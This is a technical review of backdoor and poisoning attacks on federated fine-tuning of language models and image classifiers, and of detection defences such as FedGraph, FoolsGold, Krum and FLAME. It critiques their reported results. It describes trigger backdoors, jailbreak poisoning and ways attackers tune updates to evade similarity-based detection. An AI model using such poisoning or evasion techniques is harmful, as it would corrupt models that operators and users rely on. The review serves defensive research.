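The main experiments on large language models gave conflicting results on whether malicious updates stand out. Chen and colleagues found that malicious updates resembled each other much more than honest ones did, and their defence, FedGraph, flagged 95.5% of malicious updates in its main test. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, trained a closely related model with the same LoRA settings and found no such pattern. Both the honest and the malicious clients' data differed greatly between the two studies, which probably explains the conflicting results better than any general property of language models does.

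### What a LoRA update contains

LoRA leaves each of the model's original weight matrices, *W*, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, *B* has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, *A* has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they contain only 262,144 weights. Adapting two such matrices in each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers gives 16,777,216 trained weights, which matches the number that Chen and colleagues report. In federated instruction tuning, where clients train a model on pairs of requests and responses, the LoRA matrices are the only weights that clients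 and server exchange, as *ProtegoFed* (2026) explains.

The server therefore compares changes to *A* and *B* instead of the resulting change to *W*. Suppose *A* and *B* are single numbers that both start at 1, and *s* is 1. One client raises *A* to 2 and another raises *B* to 2. Both updates raise the product from 1 to 2, so they change the model in the same way, but as vectors they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. Averaging them gives *A* = *B* = 1.5 and a product of 2.25 rather than 2.

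This is less of a problem when clients start from the same weights. Fine-tuning normally starts with *B* set to zero and *A* set to random numbers. The first training step then changes only *B*, in a direction that depends on *A*, so two clients with identical data but different random values in *A* could send unrelated updates. In federated training, the server sends the same *A* and *B* to every client, which keeps the updates comparable within a round.

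Some parts of a LoRA update may be more useful for detection than others. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) studies clients whose underlying models differ and concludes that the LoRA matrices from the middle feature layers vary too much between clients to be suitable for detecting poison.

An attacker also has more freedom with generated text than with labels, because the malicious responses can be all the same or all different. The attack may not need a trigger, because training a model to answer some harmful requests can make it answer others.

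### How FedGraph finds malicious clients

FedGraph first computes the cosine similarity between every pair of LoRA updates. It draws a graph with one point per client and links two clients if their similarity is above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers. Degree centrality is the client's number of links. Betweenness centrality measures how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, which is high for a client that connects separate groups. Closeness centrality is higher when the client has short paths to the rest of the graph.

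The server groups the clients by these three numbers using HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in FLAME, and requires a group to contain more than half of the clients. Clients outside the group get zero weight. With ten clients, a group needs at least six members, so if four are malicious, a group without malicious members can form only if all six honest clients occupy similar positions in the graph.

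Chen and colleagues give the three numbers for two examples, each with four malicious and six honest clients. In one, every malicious client has three links and the honest clients have none, which fits the paper's claim that malicious updates are similar while honest ones are diverse. In the other, every malicious client again has three links, but every honest client has five. These counts would result if each client were linked to all the others of its own kind and to no one else. All the honest updates would then have cosine similarities above 0.8 to each other, so they would not be diverse.

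FedGraph succeeds in both examples because it doesn't assume which kind of client is more alike. It searches for a majority of clients in similar positions, whether they all have five links or none. It therefore depends less than FoolsGold on how varied the honest clients are but, unlike FoolsGold, it needs an honest majority.

The role of betweenness is less clear. Removing it lowered the average true positive rate from 95.5% to 84.5%, the largest drop for any of the three measures. Yet betweenness is zero for all ten clients in both examples, so it can't help separate them there. It presumably matters in rounds where some client has links to both groups.

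### FedGraph's results on three models

Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with ten clients, all of which took part in every round. Up to four were malicious. Half of each malicious client's data was poisoned, and the client multiplied its update by 1.2 before sending it. The number of training rounds is 20 in the main text but 10 in the appendix. The researchers used five types of trigger, including a single made-up word ("BadMagic"), a sentence about the current year and a set of words that had to appear together.

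The table gives the average success rate over the five triggers, first under plain averaging and then under FedGraph:

| Attacker's goal | LLaMA | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 47% → 7% | 32% → 0% | 43% → 9% |
| Respond negatively | 68% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 24% → 1% |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 61% → 7% | 56% → 2% | 32% → 1% |
| Misclassify film reviews | 72% → 41% | 70% → 39% | 61% → 42% |

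These are large improvements, although the last row contradicts the abstract's claim that FedGraph consistently reduces success to below 10%. The remaining 41% on LLaMA may not be a surviving backdoor, because the model gave the attacker's preferred label about 40% of the time even without the trigger. The trigger had raised that rate from 45% to 72% under plain averaging.

On harmful requests, the trigger made little difference to the undefended LLaMA model. FedGraph reduced the success rate without the trigger from 44% to 0.4%, but the trigger sentence about the current year still worked 21% of the time, so a hidden backdoor partly survived even though the more visible damage almost disappeared.

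Chen and colleagues report detection rates on LLaMA for the second task in the table, negative responses. They compare FedGraph with FLAME and with FreqFed, which converts the clients' weights into frequencies and clusters the low ones.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 15.94% | 49.50% |
| FreqFed | 23.25% | 51.66% |
| FedGraph | 95.50% | 2.33% |

FLAME's true positive rate should probably be 19.00%, the average of the five results in the paper. With either figure, FLAME was more likely to exclude an honest client than a malicious one. If four of ten clients are malicious, a defence with these rates keeps on average about 3.2 malicious clients and 3.0 honest ones, so the malicious share rises from 40% to about 52%. This may be why the attacks succeeded slightly more often under FLAME (74%) than under plain averaging (68%).

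The failure makes sense if the malicious updates are more alike than the honest ones. Four closely matching attackers would then need only one or two honest clients with similar updates to form the majority group that FLAME looks for, as with the sybils in Case A, the worked example with varied honest clients.

### An old assumption and a missing comparison

The main observation behind FedGraph is that malicious clients resemble each other because they share a goal. FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues published in 2018, rests on the same assumption, although Chen and colleagues present it as specific to language models. Their paper neither cites FoolsGold nor compares FedGraph with it, even in the appendices, so its results don't show whether the graph and clustering improve on a simpler rule that reduces the weight of very similar clients.

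FoolsGold should do well when the honest clients have no links. If each honest client's highest similarity were 0.7 and each malicious client's were 0.95, FoolsGold would keep the honest clients and remove the malicious ones. The example in which honest clients also have links above 0.8 is harder. With highest similarities of 0.9 for honest clients and 0.95 for malicious ones, the malicious clients would keep half of their weight. If these numbers were swapped, the honest clients would lose half of theirs. If FedGraph has an advantage, it is most likely in cases like these, and a direct comparison would reveal it.

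FedGraph also shares FoolsGold's difficulty with lone attackers. With one malicious client, the method's true positive rate fell to 30–40%, and its false positive rate was 8–14%. A lone attacker has no accomplice to link to, so if the honest clients have no links either, its position in the graph is the same as theirs.

Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little because one malicious client rarely succeeds anyway. Its average success rate was about 10% under plain averaging. But when they tested three malicious clients with the current-year trigger, FedGraph flagged 17% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

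### Problems with the FedGraph evidence

The poor results for FLAME and FreqFed come from researchers who were promoting a competing defence. The results may still be right, but they could depend heavily on implementation details. For example, FLAME compares whole models, so if an implementation included LLaMA's frozen weights, the cosine similarity between any two clients' models would be nearly 1.

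It is also unclear whether the models still worked. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that guesses uniformly among *N* possible tokens (words or parts of words) has a perplexity of *N*. LLaMA2 chooses from 32,000 tokens and Qwen2.5 from about 152,000. The reported perplexity under plain averaging was 255,749, which is worse than random guessing for either model.

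FedGraph's perplexity was far lower, at 353, but still very poor for a model of this kind. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.013, compared with 0.010 for plain averaging. The main task may therefore have failed whichever rule the server used.

Other results suggest that the undefended model hadn't broken down completely. On LLaMA, it gave the attacker's negative response 68% of the time with a trigger and 1% without one, so it still responded differently to the two kinds of request. The perplexity figures may instead reflect a measurement problem. Until someone resolves this, FedGraph's results are better evidence that it can identify malicious updates than that it keeps the model useful.

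The paper also doesn't show that detection rates stay the same across tasks. It reports attack success rates for three models and four tasks, but detection rates for only one model and one task. Chen and colleagues tested different similarity thresholds on that same model and task. Average true positive rates ranged from 85% at a threshold of 0.7 to 96% at 0.9, so small errors in the threshold do little harm there. On another task, honest updates might be so similar, or so different, that a useful threshold would be below 0.7 or above 0.9.

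### Uneven data and FedGraph

Chen and colleagues varied how unevenly they divided the data among clients, but only by text length. They sorted examples into five length categories and used a Dirichlet distribution, with an α of 0.9 in the main tests, to decide how many of each a client received. One client could have mostly long texts and another mostly short ones, but they did not deliberately vary the subject or the kind of request between clients.

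| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 100 | IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGraph, true positive rate | 85.25% | 93.55% | 98.25% | 98.25% | 91.75% |
| FedGraph, false positive rate | 5.00% | 2.83% | 1.00% | 0.67% | 3.00% |
| Plain averaging, attack success | 55.85% | 61.82% | 67.72% | 72.92% | 66.15% |

The researchers conclude that uneven data strengthens attacks, but in their table attacks succeeded less often on average with uneven data (α = 0.1) than with IID data. The text gives the success rate at α = 0.1 as 61.82%, but that is the result for α = 0.5. There is also no good evidence that uneven data weakens attacks, because nearly all of the difference comes from one attack, whose success rate fell from 50% with IID data to 6% at α = 0.1. The other four averaged 70% with IID data and 68% at α = 0.1.

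The effect on detection is also uncertain. FedGraph's true positive rate was 6.5 percentage points lower at an α of 0.1 than with IID data. But it was also 6.5 points lower with IID data than at an α of 100, which should divide the data in almost the same way. The one striking result was for the current-year trigger at an α of 0.1, where FedGraph flagged only 56% of malicious updates. Even then, the attack never succeeded in the final test.

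### Attacks that need no trigger

Ye and colleagues used a simpler attack, in which the malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. They took some of these pairs from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and generated others with a language model. The honest clients trained on ordinary conversations from the LMSYS-Chat or WildChat datasets. Seven clients were honest and three were malicious, each with 500 examples, and the base model was LLaMA2-7B.

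With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the share of responses that an automatic judge rated safe fell from 66% without an attack to 26% with one. Under the same attack, the share was 25% with FoolsGold as the defence and 28% with Krum. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients were both teaching the model to answer in detail without refusing, so their updates were hard to tell apart even though only the malicious answers were harmful.

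The experiment was also unusually difficult for these defences because the server selected only three of the ten clients in each round, a problem that would arise with an image classifier too. Each round had an 18% chance of including at least two of the three malicious clients and a 53% chance of including exactly one, so FoolsGold usually had no pair of attackers to compare unless it used each client's history. Krum's proof doesn't allow for even one malicious client among three.

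Ye and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing the updates of all ten clients in a separate test. Six clients had honest data from three sources, and four had malicious data from two sources. The cosine similarities between updates showed no visible groups, and Krum gave two honest clients zero weight. However, they compared the updates in round 100, at the end of training, when the learning rate was almost zero and the clients may have had little left to learn in common. The malicious updates could have been more alike earlier.

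### The same attack on two models

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same attack on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same data sources, three malicious clients out of ten and three clients per round. Only the model changed between the two sets of tests, which makes this one of the better experiments on task generality. The table gives the share of responses that the automatic judge rated safe, averaged over four combinations of honest and malicious data.

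| | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.5% | 95.9% |
| Attack, plain averaging | 10.2% | 34.9% |
| Attack, FoolsGold | 11.0% | 45.9% |
| Attack, Multi-Krum | 11.3% | 59.2% |
| Attack, FLAME | 11.2% | 63.8% |

On Llama, none of the three defences recovered more than about 2% of the safety the attack had removed. On Qwen, FLAME recovered 47%, Multi-Krum 40% and FoolsGold 18%. Tao and colleagues conclude that traditional defences fail when clients use methods such as LoRA, which is fair for Llama but too strong for Qwen. A result on one language model doesn't guarantee the same result on another, even when everything else stays the same.

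FoolsGold's effect on Qwen also varied widely with the data, which the average doesn't show. FoolsGold raised the share of safe responses by 17 and 20 percentage points in the two settings where the malicious data came from BeaverTails. With generated malicious data, it raised the share by 14 points when the honest clients had WildChat and lowered it by 7.5 points when they had LMSYS-Chat.

Tao and colleagues' own defence shows that the updates contained more information than these rules used. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on labelled honest and malicious updates. It uses only the changes to the *B* matrices in the model's first layer, scaled to the same length, so it relies on direction, as cosine similarity does. One version uses only the updates that clients send at the end of local training. On Llama, with three malicious clients, this version flagged every malicious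 update and between 2.5% and 7.5% of honest ones.

The researchers trained the probe to recognise malicious directions using data from the same sources as the attack, whereas FoolsGold relies on how similar the clients are. An operator who doesn't know what the attacker's data looks like can't train the same probe. LoRA must also start from the same random values when the probe is trained and when it is used, and Tao and colleagues warn that the probe may transfer poorly between models. Its precision declined as training went on and the updates changed.

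A stronger version makes almost no errors, but it requires each client to train a second set of LoRA matrices from a fixed starting point. The server uses the second set only for detection. A malicious client could train it on harmless data and the first set on poisoned data, so the near-perfect results depend on attackers using poisoned data for both.

### Why the results differ

Malicious updates looked alike in Chen and colleagues' experiments but not in Ye and colleagues', and one likely reason is that the attackers used different kinds of responses. In Chen and colleagues' examples of the negative-response attack, the model learns to insult the user whenever the trigger appears. If every malicious client repeats such a response in half of its data, they all push the model towards the same few words. Ye and colleagues' attackers supplied many different answers to many different requests.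 Chen and colleagues' attack is closer to flipping all labels to one class, which also pushes sybils' updates in a common direction.

Repetition can't explain FedGraph's success on harmful requests, where the malicious answers varied. The honest clients' data may explain it. In that test, Chen and colleagues used requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and made sure the honest examples contained refusals. Honest and malicious clients therefore trained the model to respond in opposite ways to the same kind of request. In Ye and colleagues' test, most honest conversations were unrelated to safety, and both kinds of client trained the model to answer.

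This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two teams also used different numbers of clients per round and different base models. Still, "a jailbreak attack on LLaMA" is too vague a description of a test, because the same defence could separate malicious clients from honest ones easily when the honest data contains refusals and barely at all when it contains ordinary conversation.

In either case, some poisoning may not separate malicious clients from benign ones. *ProtegoFed* considers poisoned examples scattered among clients' datasets, including those of benign clients. If every client has some poisoned examples, comparing clients may reveal which have more, but excluding a few clients won't produce a clean model.

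### When malicious text updates are the outliers

The opposite assumption, that malicious clients are the unusual ones, can also work on text. In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 200 clients, up to 40% of which replaced the words the model should predict with incorrect ones. Their defence examines only the weights of the normalisation layers, which control the scale of signals inside the model. It measures how far each client's changes are from the median client's, checks whether the clients form one group or two, and, if there are two, keeps the one with smaller deviations.

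With 40% of clients malicious, FedLNS had lower perplexity than all six alternatives on three kinds of model, by up to 18.57%, for both IID and non-IID data. The attack may have favoured FedLNS, because malicious clients that teach different wrong words have less in common than those that all teach the same insult. The researchers also exclude sybils and attackers that imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers. They trained their models from scratch, so honest clients still had much to learn in common. This may not be true in fine-tuning.

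Li, Cai and colleagues test their defence on pretrained models, fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 with LoRA to classify news stories and questions. One of their datasets is AG News, which Zhang and colleagues also used for Dim-Krum. The defence checks for relations among several LoRA updates, since comparing clients two at a time may miss patterns that involve a larger group. They report 1.21% higher accuracy than existing defences against attackers who keep their LoRA weights close to the current global model. An accuracy difference of this size is weak evidence of how many malicious updates the defence detected. Choosing a news topic is also much closer to the earlier classification tasks than to writing a response.

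### Vision-language models

Clients can train a vision-language model, or the server can use one to help defend a different model. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* takes the second approach with a method called CLIP-Fed. The clients train an ordinary image classifier, and the server repairs it using CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text.

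Before training, the server uses a multimodal language model to create images of the classes, such as a small aeroplane beneath a cloudy sky, so it needs no client data. In each round, it clusters the clients' models, removes the suspicious ones and combines the rest. It then trains the combined classifier to represent the created images more like CLIP does. This should weaken the connection between a trigger and the attacker's label, because CLIP never learned that connection from the malicious clients.

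The paper compares CLIP-Fed with FoolsGold and FLAME on the CIFAR datasets. For an attack that puts a small visible pattern in the image, the success rates were:

| | Plain averaging | FoolsGold | FLAME | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.11% | 83.87% | 3.55% | 2.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.12% | 88.75% | 38.02% | 0.39% |

These results concern defending image classifiers and don't show whether FoolsGold or FLAME would protect CLIP itself if clients were fine-tuning it. FoolsGold also did badly here, which complicates the idea that similarity-based defences work on images but fail on language models. FLAME nearly eliminated the attack with ten classes but let it succeed 38% of the time with a hundred, though both tasks used images. CLIP-Fed's advantage on CIFAR-100 can't be credited to a better comparison of updates, since much of it may come from the repair after the server combines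 them.

None of the experiments described here tests a similarity-based defence on federated training of vision-language models, on vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), or on prompt tuning of models like CLIP. In prompt tuning, clients leave the model unchanged and train only a few vectors that they add to its input. An update of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each would have 8,192 weights, about 2,000 times fewer than in the LLaMA experiments. A shorter update could make a backdoor easier to find by leaving out irrelevant weights. It could also make honest and malicious updates more alike, because both could change only the same few vectors.

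## Experiments that vary one condition until the defence fails

Most experiments on language models changed the data, the attack and the model together, so any of these could explain why their results conflict. The cause of a failure is easier to find when researchers change one condition, such as the number of attackers, and keep the rest fixed. Most experiments of this kind use image classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues ran some on text when they tested Dim-Krum.

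### The number of attackers and their goals

FoolsGold assumes that at least two clients take part in any attack. Fung and colleagues tested it with a single client that tried to plant a backdoor in an MNIST classifier, so that the model would classify any image with a white pixel in the corner as a 7. The backdoor never worked, but accuracy on the test images fell below 80% because FoolsGold had also penalised an honest client and the model classified few of the real 7s correctly. The attack success rate alone would have made the defence look completely successful.

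FoolsGold's designers propose running Multi-Krum alongside it to stop lone attackers. They tested the pair on MNIST against five sybils and one independent attacker, whose updates pointed straight at the poisoned model in every round. FoolsGold alone did not stop the independent attacker, and Multi-Krum alone, set to remove one update, did not stop the sybils. Together they stopped both attacks. But the independent attacker may have been an easy target, because an update that covers the whole distance to the poisoned model is probably much longer than an honest one.

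Defences that look for outliers, by contrast, get worse as more attackers join. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of malicious clients from one to four out of ten. The table gives the average attack success rate over their four text datasets and four attacks.

| Malicious clients | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.35% | 97.13% | 98.60% | 99.07% |
| Krum | 53.69% | 74.43% | 87.57% | 96.28% |
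| Dim-Krum | 18.39% | 24.37% | 35.74% | 53.68% |

With four attackers, Krum was hardly better than no defence. Much of Dim-Krum's decline comes from always keeping six of the ten updates. With one attacker, it can keep any six of the nine honest clients, but with four it has to pick exactly the six honest clients to exclude every attacker. The attackers also make each other look more normal. Dim-Krum scores a client by its distance to its five nearest neighbours, and three of those can be the other attackers, so an attacker needs only two honest clients nearby.

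The defence can fail earlier on non-IID data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) proposes AlignIns, a defence that compares the overall direction of the updates and the signs of their most important weights. In the paper's tests on non-IID images, Multi-Krum stopped working once more than 20% of clients were malicious and those clients kept their updates small. In the worst case, the model correctly classified only 0.02% of the images that contained the trigger.

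FoolsGold's performance also depends on whether the attackers share a goal. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured detection rates on CIFAR-10 when between 30% and 70% of clients were malicious. In some tests all the attackers planted the same backdoor, and in others each had its own trigger and target class. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Attackers | FoolsGold | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
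|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, same backdoor | 100.0% / 34.2% | 100.0% / 71.4% | 100.0% / 14.3% |
| 50%, same backdoor | 100.0% / 27.1% | 3.0% / 97.0% | 21.5% / 57.3% |
| 70%, same backdoor | 100.0% / 12.8% | 29.0% / 98.9% | 31.3% / 57.8% |
| 30%, different backdoors | 37.5% / 48.4% | 100.0% / 57.1% | 55.2% / 18.9% |
| 50%, different backdoors | 33.3% / 54.6% | 63.7% / 36.3% | 19.2% / 40.6% |
| 70%, different backdoors | 23.4% / 62.7% | 36.9% / 80.7% | 10.6% / 74.8% |

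FoolsGold flagged every attacker when they shared a backdoor, even when they were the majority, but when their backdoors differed, it flagged honest clients more often than malicious ones. By contrast, when half of the clients planted the same backdoor, Multi-Krum kept nearly all of the attackers and removed nearly all of the other clients.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who used different parts of a trigger but had the same target class. FoolsGold again flagged them all, which suggests that a shared target class is enough for detection. The AlignIns tests contradict this. Against the same type of attack on non-IID CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 42.20% of the time with FoolsGold and 42.24% with plain averaging. In a stronger version of the attack, the rates were 63.56% and 71.64%. Removing every attacker would have prevented the backdoor. The two teams used different networks and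 may have divided the data differently, so Li and colleagues' 100% detection rate may not hold beyond their own set-up.

The variety of attackers' goals may depend on the type of data, though the number of attackers doesn't. If a sentiment classifier has only two classes, attackers who don't know each other will often choose the same target class. They are less likely to agree if there are 100 classes, and with a text generator they can choose any output as their target. FoolsGold may therefore have more trouble with unrelated attackers on text generation than on classification, but these experiments didn't test this.

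### Differences among honest clients

FoolsGold kept the success rate of attacks by five sybils below 1% regardless of how Fung and colleagues divided MNIST and VGGFace2 among the honest clients. They also tested five levels of data overlap among the honest clients with five among the sybils, and the rate stayed below 1% in all 25 combinations. Even when all the honest clients had random samples, the sybils' updates stood out in the final layer's weights for the two classes the sybils were trying to confuse.

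These results show that the attack failed, but not how many honest clients lost influence. The AlignIns tests give some indication, because they include the models' accuracy on non-IID data with no attackers at all:

| | Plain averaging | FoolsGold | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.05% | 85.97% | 70.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.33% | 62.77% | 45.10% |

FoolsGold barely lowered performance here, while Multi-Krum lowered it by 14 and 18 percentage points. This agrees with Fung and colleagues' finding that Multi-Krum removes honest clients when their updates vary more than the sybils' do.

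Attackers who only want to make the model worse benefit from uneven data too. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* reports that, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious, accuracy under Multi-Krum fell from 86.87% on IID data to 67.99% on the most uneven of four data splits. With 20% malicious, it fell from 86.39% to 65.61%. Doubling the number of attackers changed accuracy by about three points at most, far less than the roughly 20-point change from splitting the same images differently.

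Li and colleagues measured how uneven data affects detection. Ten clients took part in each round, and one of them was malicious. The researchers used the same type of network for photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and handwritten characters (EMNIST), and lowered α to divide the data more unevenly. Each cell again gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Dataset | α | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FoolsGold |
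|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 93.5% / 34.1% | 99.0% / 33.4% | 44.0% / 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 62.0% / 37.6% | 69.0% / 36.8% | 47.5% / 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 57.5% / 38.1% | 62.0% / 37.5% | 60.5% / 57.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 98.0% / 22.4% | 97.0% / 22.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 96.0% / 22.7% | 95.0% / 22.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 2.0% / 33.1% | 5.0% / 32.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
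| EMNIST | 0.9 | 100.0% / 22.2% | 100.0% / 22.0% | 52.0% / 39.1% |
| EMNIST | 0.6 | 98.0% / 22.4% | 97.0% / 22.3% | 35.0% / 41.7% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 9.0% / 32.3% | 9.0% / 32.1% | 40.0% / 48.2% |

Multi-Krum and FLAME got worse on all three datasets because they removed the wrong clients, not because they removed fewer. Judging by their rates, both removed an average of four clients per round on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets, whatever the value of α. Removing three of ten clients at random would catch the attacker 30% of the time, so a rate of 2% means that the malicious update looked more normal than most of the honest ones.

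The size of the updates helps explain this. On CIFAR-10 with an α of 0.3, Li and colleagues found that the attacker's updates were slightly smaller than most honest clients'. Honest clients with large updates were the most likely to be misjudged.

The table also shows the risk of testing a defence at only one level of unevenness. At an α of 0.6, Multi-Krum looks reliable on CIFAR-100 and mediocre on CIFAR-10. At 0.3, it still catches the attacker more than half the time on CIFAR-10, but almost never on CIFAR-100.

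A moderate drop in detection can also make a backdoor much more effective. The attack on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 rounds, so with a true positive rate of 93.5%, Multi-Krum missed the attacker about 13 times, and the backdoor worked 34.1% of the time. With a rate of 62.0%, it missed the attacker about 76 times, and the backdoor worked 88.9% of the time. At an α of 0.9, FLAME missed only about two malicious updates and limited the backdoor's success rate to 9.9%.

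FoolsGold couldn't tell honest clients from malicious ones in any of these tests, as expected with a lone attacker. More surprisingly, it flagged more honest clients on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST as the data became more uneven. Uneven data makes honest clients more varied, which should lead FoolsGold to flag fewer of them, but a Dirichlet split can also make two clients more alike, for example by giving both mostly photographs of ships. FoolsGold scores each client by its closest match, so it may penalise both even if they resemble no other client. Such pairs couldn't occur in Fung and colleagues' main tests, which gave each client a class of its own.

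On text, Zhang and colleagues tested one non-IID division, with an α of 0.9 and one attacker:

| | Attack success, IID | Attack success, non-IID | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.35% | 92.00% | 86.66% | 85.40% |
| Krum | 53.69% | 69.61% | 86.52% | 81.67% |
| Dim-Krum | 18.39% | 57.25% | 84.59% | 78.29% |

The attack became slightly weaker under plain averaging, so the increase under Dim-Krum must come from the defence. Uneven data did slightly more damage than adding three attackers. Dim-Krum also lost about six percentage points of accuracy, probably because it rejected honest clients whose data the others couldn't replace.

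The same α can be a harder test on one task than on another. An α of 0.9, which Li and colleagues call mild, isn't mild for a dataset with two classes. Three of Zhang and colleagues' four datasets contain only positive and negative reviews. With these, an α of 0.9 would typically leave more than a fifth of the clients with at least 90% of their reviews in one class. An honest client with mostly positive reviews and another with mostly negative reviews can easily send updates that point in opposite directions.

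Li and colleagues propose Coward, a defence that does not compare clients. The server first trains the global model to give a chosen answer to specially marked images unrelated to the clients' task. Honest training mostly preserves this behaviour, while planting a backdoor tends to erase it, so the server removes clients whose models have lost it. On CIFAR-10 with an α of 0.3, Coward flagged 99.0% of malicious updates and 9.6% of honest ones. Li and colleagues say that it also flags more than 99% of malicious updates when there are several attackers, but their results include a rate of 86.2% when 70% of clients had different backdoors.

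Coward is evidence that the server can still detect attackers when the data is uneven, but not that it would do so on every task. Its experiments use only images, and the method works by assigning unrelated images to the classifier's existing classes. A text generator has no fixed list of classes, so the server would need another way to plant a behaviour and check for it.

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FedGuard*, tested more extreme conditions, with 30 clients, up to 90% of them malicious, and seven kinds of attack in the same round. FedGuard gives every client a small public dataset to include in its training and then checks how confident the client's model is on that data. The researchers compared it with FLTrust and with Bulyan, which filters updates using Krum and then averages the values closest to the median. With 90% of clients malicious, the models reached the following accuracy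 on IID data and on very uneven data (α = 0.01):

| | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | Fashion-MNIST, IID | Fashion-MNIST, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | 9.73% | 9.55% | 9.99% | 9.93% |
| FLTrust | 26.16% | 27.42% | 23.62% | 46.62% |
| FedGuard | 96.22% | 92.93% | 87.87% | 84.32% |

Bulyan did no better than guessing among ten classes. FLTrust also failed on IID data, and its results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, were better when the data was uneven. Differences between clients therefore can't be the main reason for these failures. Bulyan isn't meant to handle a malicious majority. FLTrust is, but its root dataset contained only 0.01% of the data, or about seven images for MNIST, too few to cover all ten digits. The experiment is weak evidence of how FLTrust would perform with a better root dataset.

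FLTrust's results also depended on the attack. In a smaller test on MNIST, Jiang and colleagues used one honest client and seven malicious ones, each with a different attack. Over ten rounds, FLTrust never accepted the client with a backdoor or the one that reversed the sign of its update, but it accepted the client with flipped labels nine times.

How much honest clients differ is the condition in this section most likely to change with the task, because a real operator can't choose how the data is divided. A defence can fail because clients differ too little or too much. For example, FoolsGold may fail with hospitals that see similar patients, and Krum with phone users who have different interests.

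### The weights that the server compares

FoolsGold also depends on sybils resembling each other in the weights it compares. Fung and colleagues tested it against two sybils that added noise to weights that didn't affect the attack. A model trained on MNIST has many such weights, because the edges of the images are nearly always black. When FoolsGold compared all 7,840 weights in the model, the noise hid the sybils' similarity and the attack succeeded.

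The remedy was to compare only the weights that most influence the model's output. The attack almost never succeeded once FoolsGold used less than 10% of the weights. But at 1%, the model's accuracy began to fall because honest clients also looked alike on so few weights, and FoolsGold penalised them. Scoring every weight by importance instead of choosing a cut-off worked about as well as the best cut-off, and the operator would not have to find the right percentage for each task.

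Choosing the right percentage would be difficult, because the best value for one model can be useless for another. Dim-Krum still worked well on text with 0.001% of the weights, but FoolsGold began to have problems on MNIST at 1%. These percentages correspond to nearly the same number of weights, about 84 for Dim-Krum and 78 for FoolsGold. The rules also use these weights differently. FoolsGold applies one set to every client, while Dim-Krum picks the weights that differ most between each pair of clients, which makes clients look less alike.

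Changing the architecture makes this problem more likely, because FoolsGold ranks weights only in the final layer. Clients that train LoRA matrices may send updates only for inner layers, and FoolsGold would then have no weights to rank.

### Attackers who know the rule

FoolsGold assumes that sybils with a common goal can't avoid resembling each other over time. Fung and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the rule and kept the sybils' similarity below a chosen limit. FoolsGold detected the sybils when the limit was above 0.27. They could escape detection at a lower limit, but each sybil had less influence on the model. The researchers estimate that, at a limit of 0.01, an attacker would need at least ten sybils for every honest client whose data opposed the attack. Under plain averaging, the attacker needs only slightly more sybils than there are such clients.

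FoolsGold therefore makes the attack harder but not impossible. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that, on their datasets, attackers with enough sybils and a low enough limit can defeat it. They add that the right limit depends on the number of honest clients, the share of weights that FoolsGold compares and how the data is divided. The figure of 0.27 comes from two sybils on MNIST, so it shouldn't be treated as a safety margin for other tasks.

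AlignIns removes clients that are too far from the median client, and the operator sets two limits on that distance. On non-IID CIFAR-10, doubling both limits from 1 to 2 raised the success rate of a simple backdoor from 1.70% to 57.47%. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised it only from 0.54% to 0.76%. Both tests were image classification, though they used different networks as well as different images. An operator who tested the looser limits only on CIFAR-100 would not have learned that they were unsafe on CIFAR-10.

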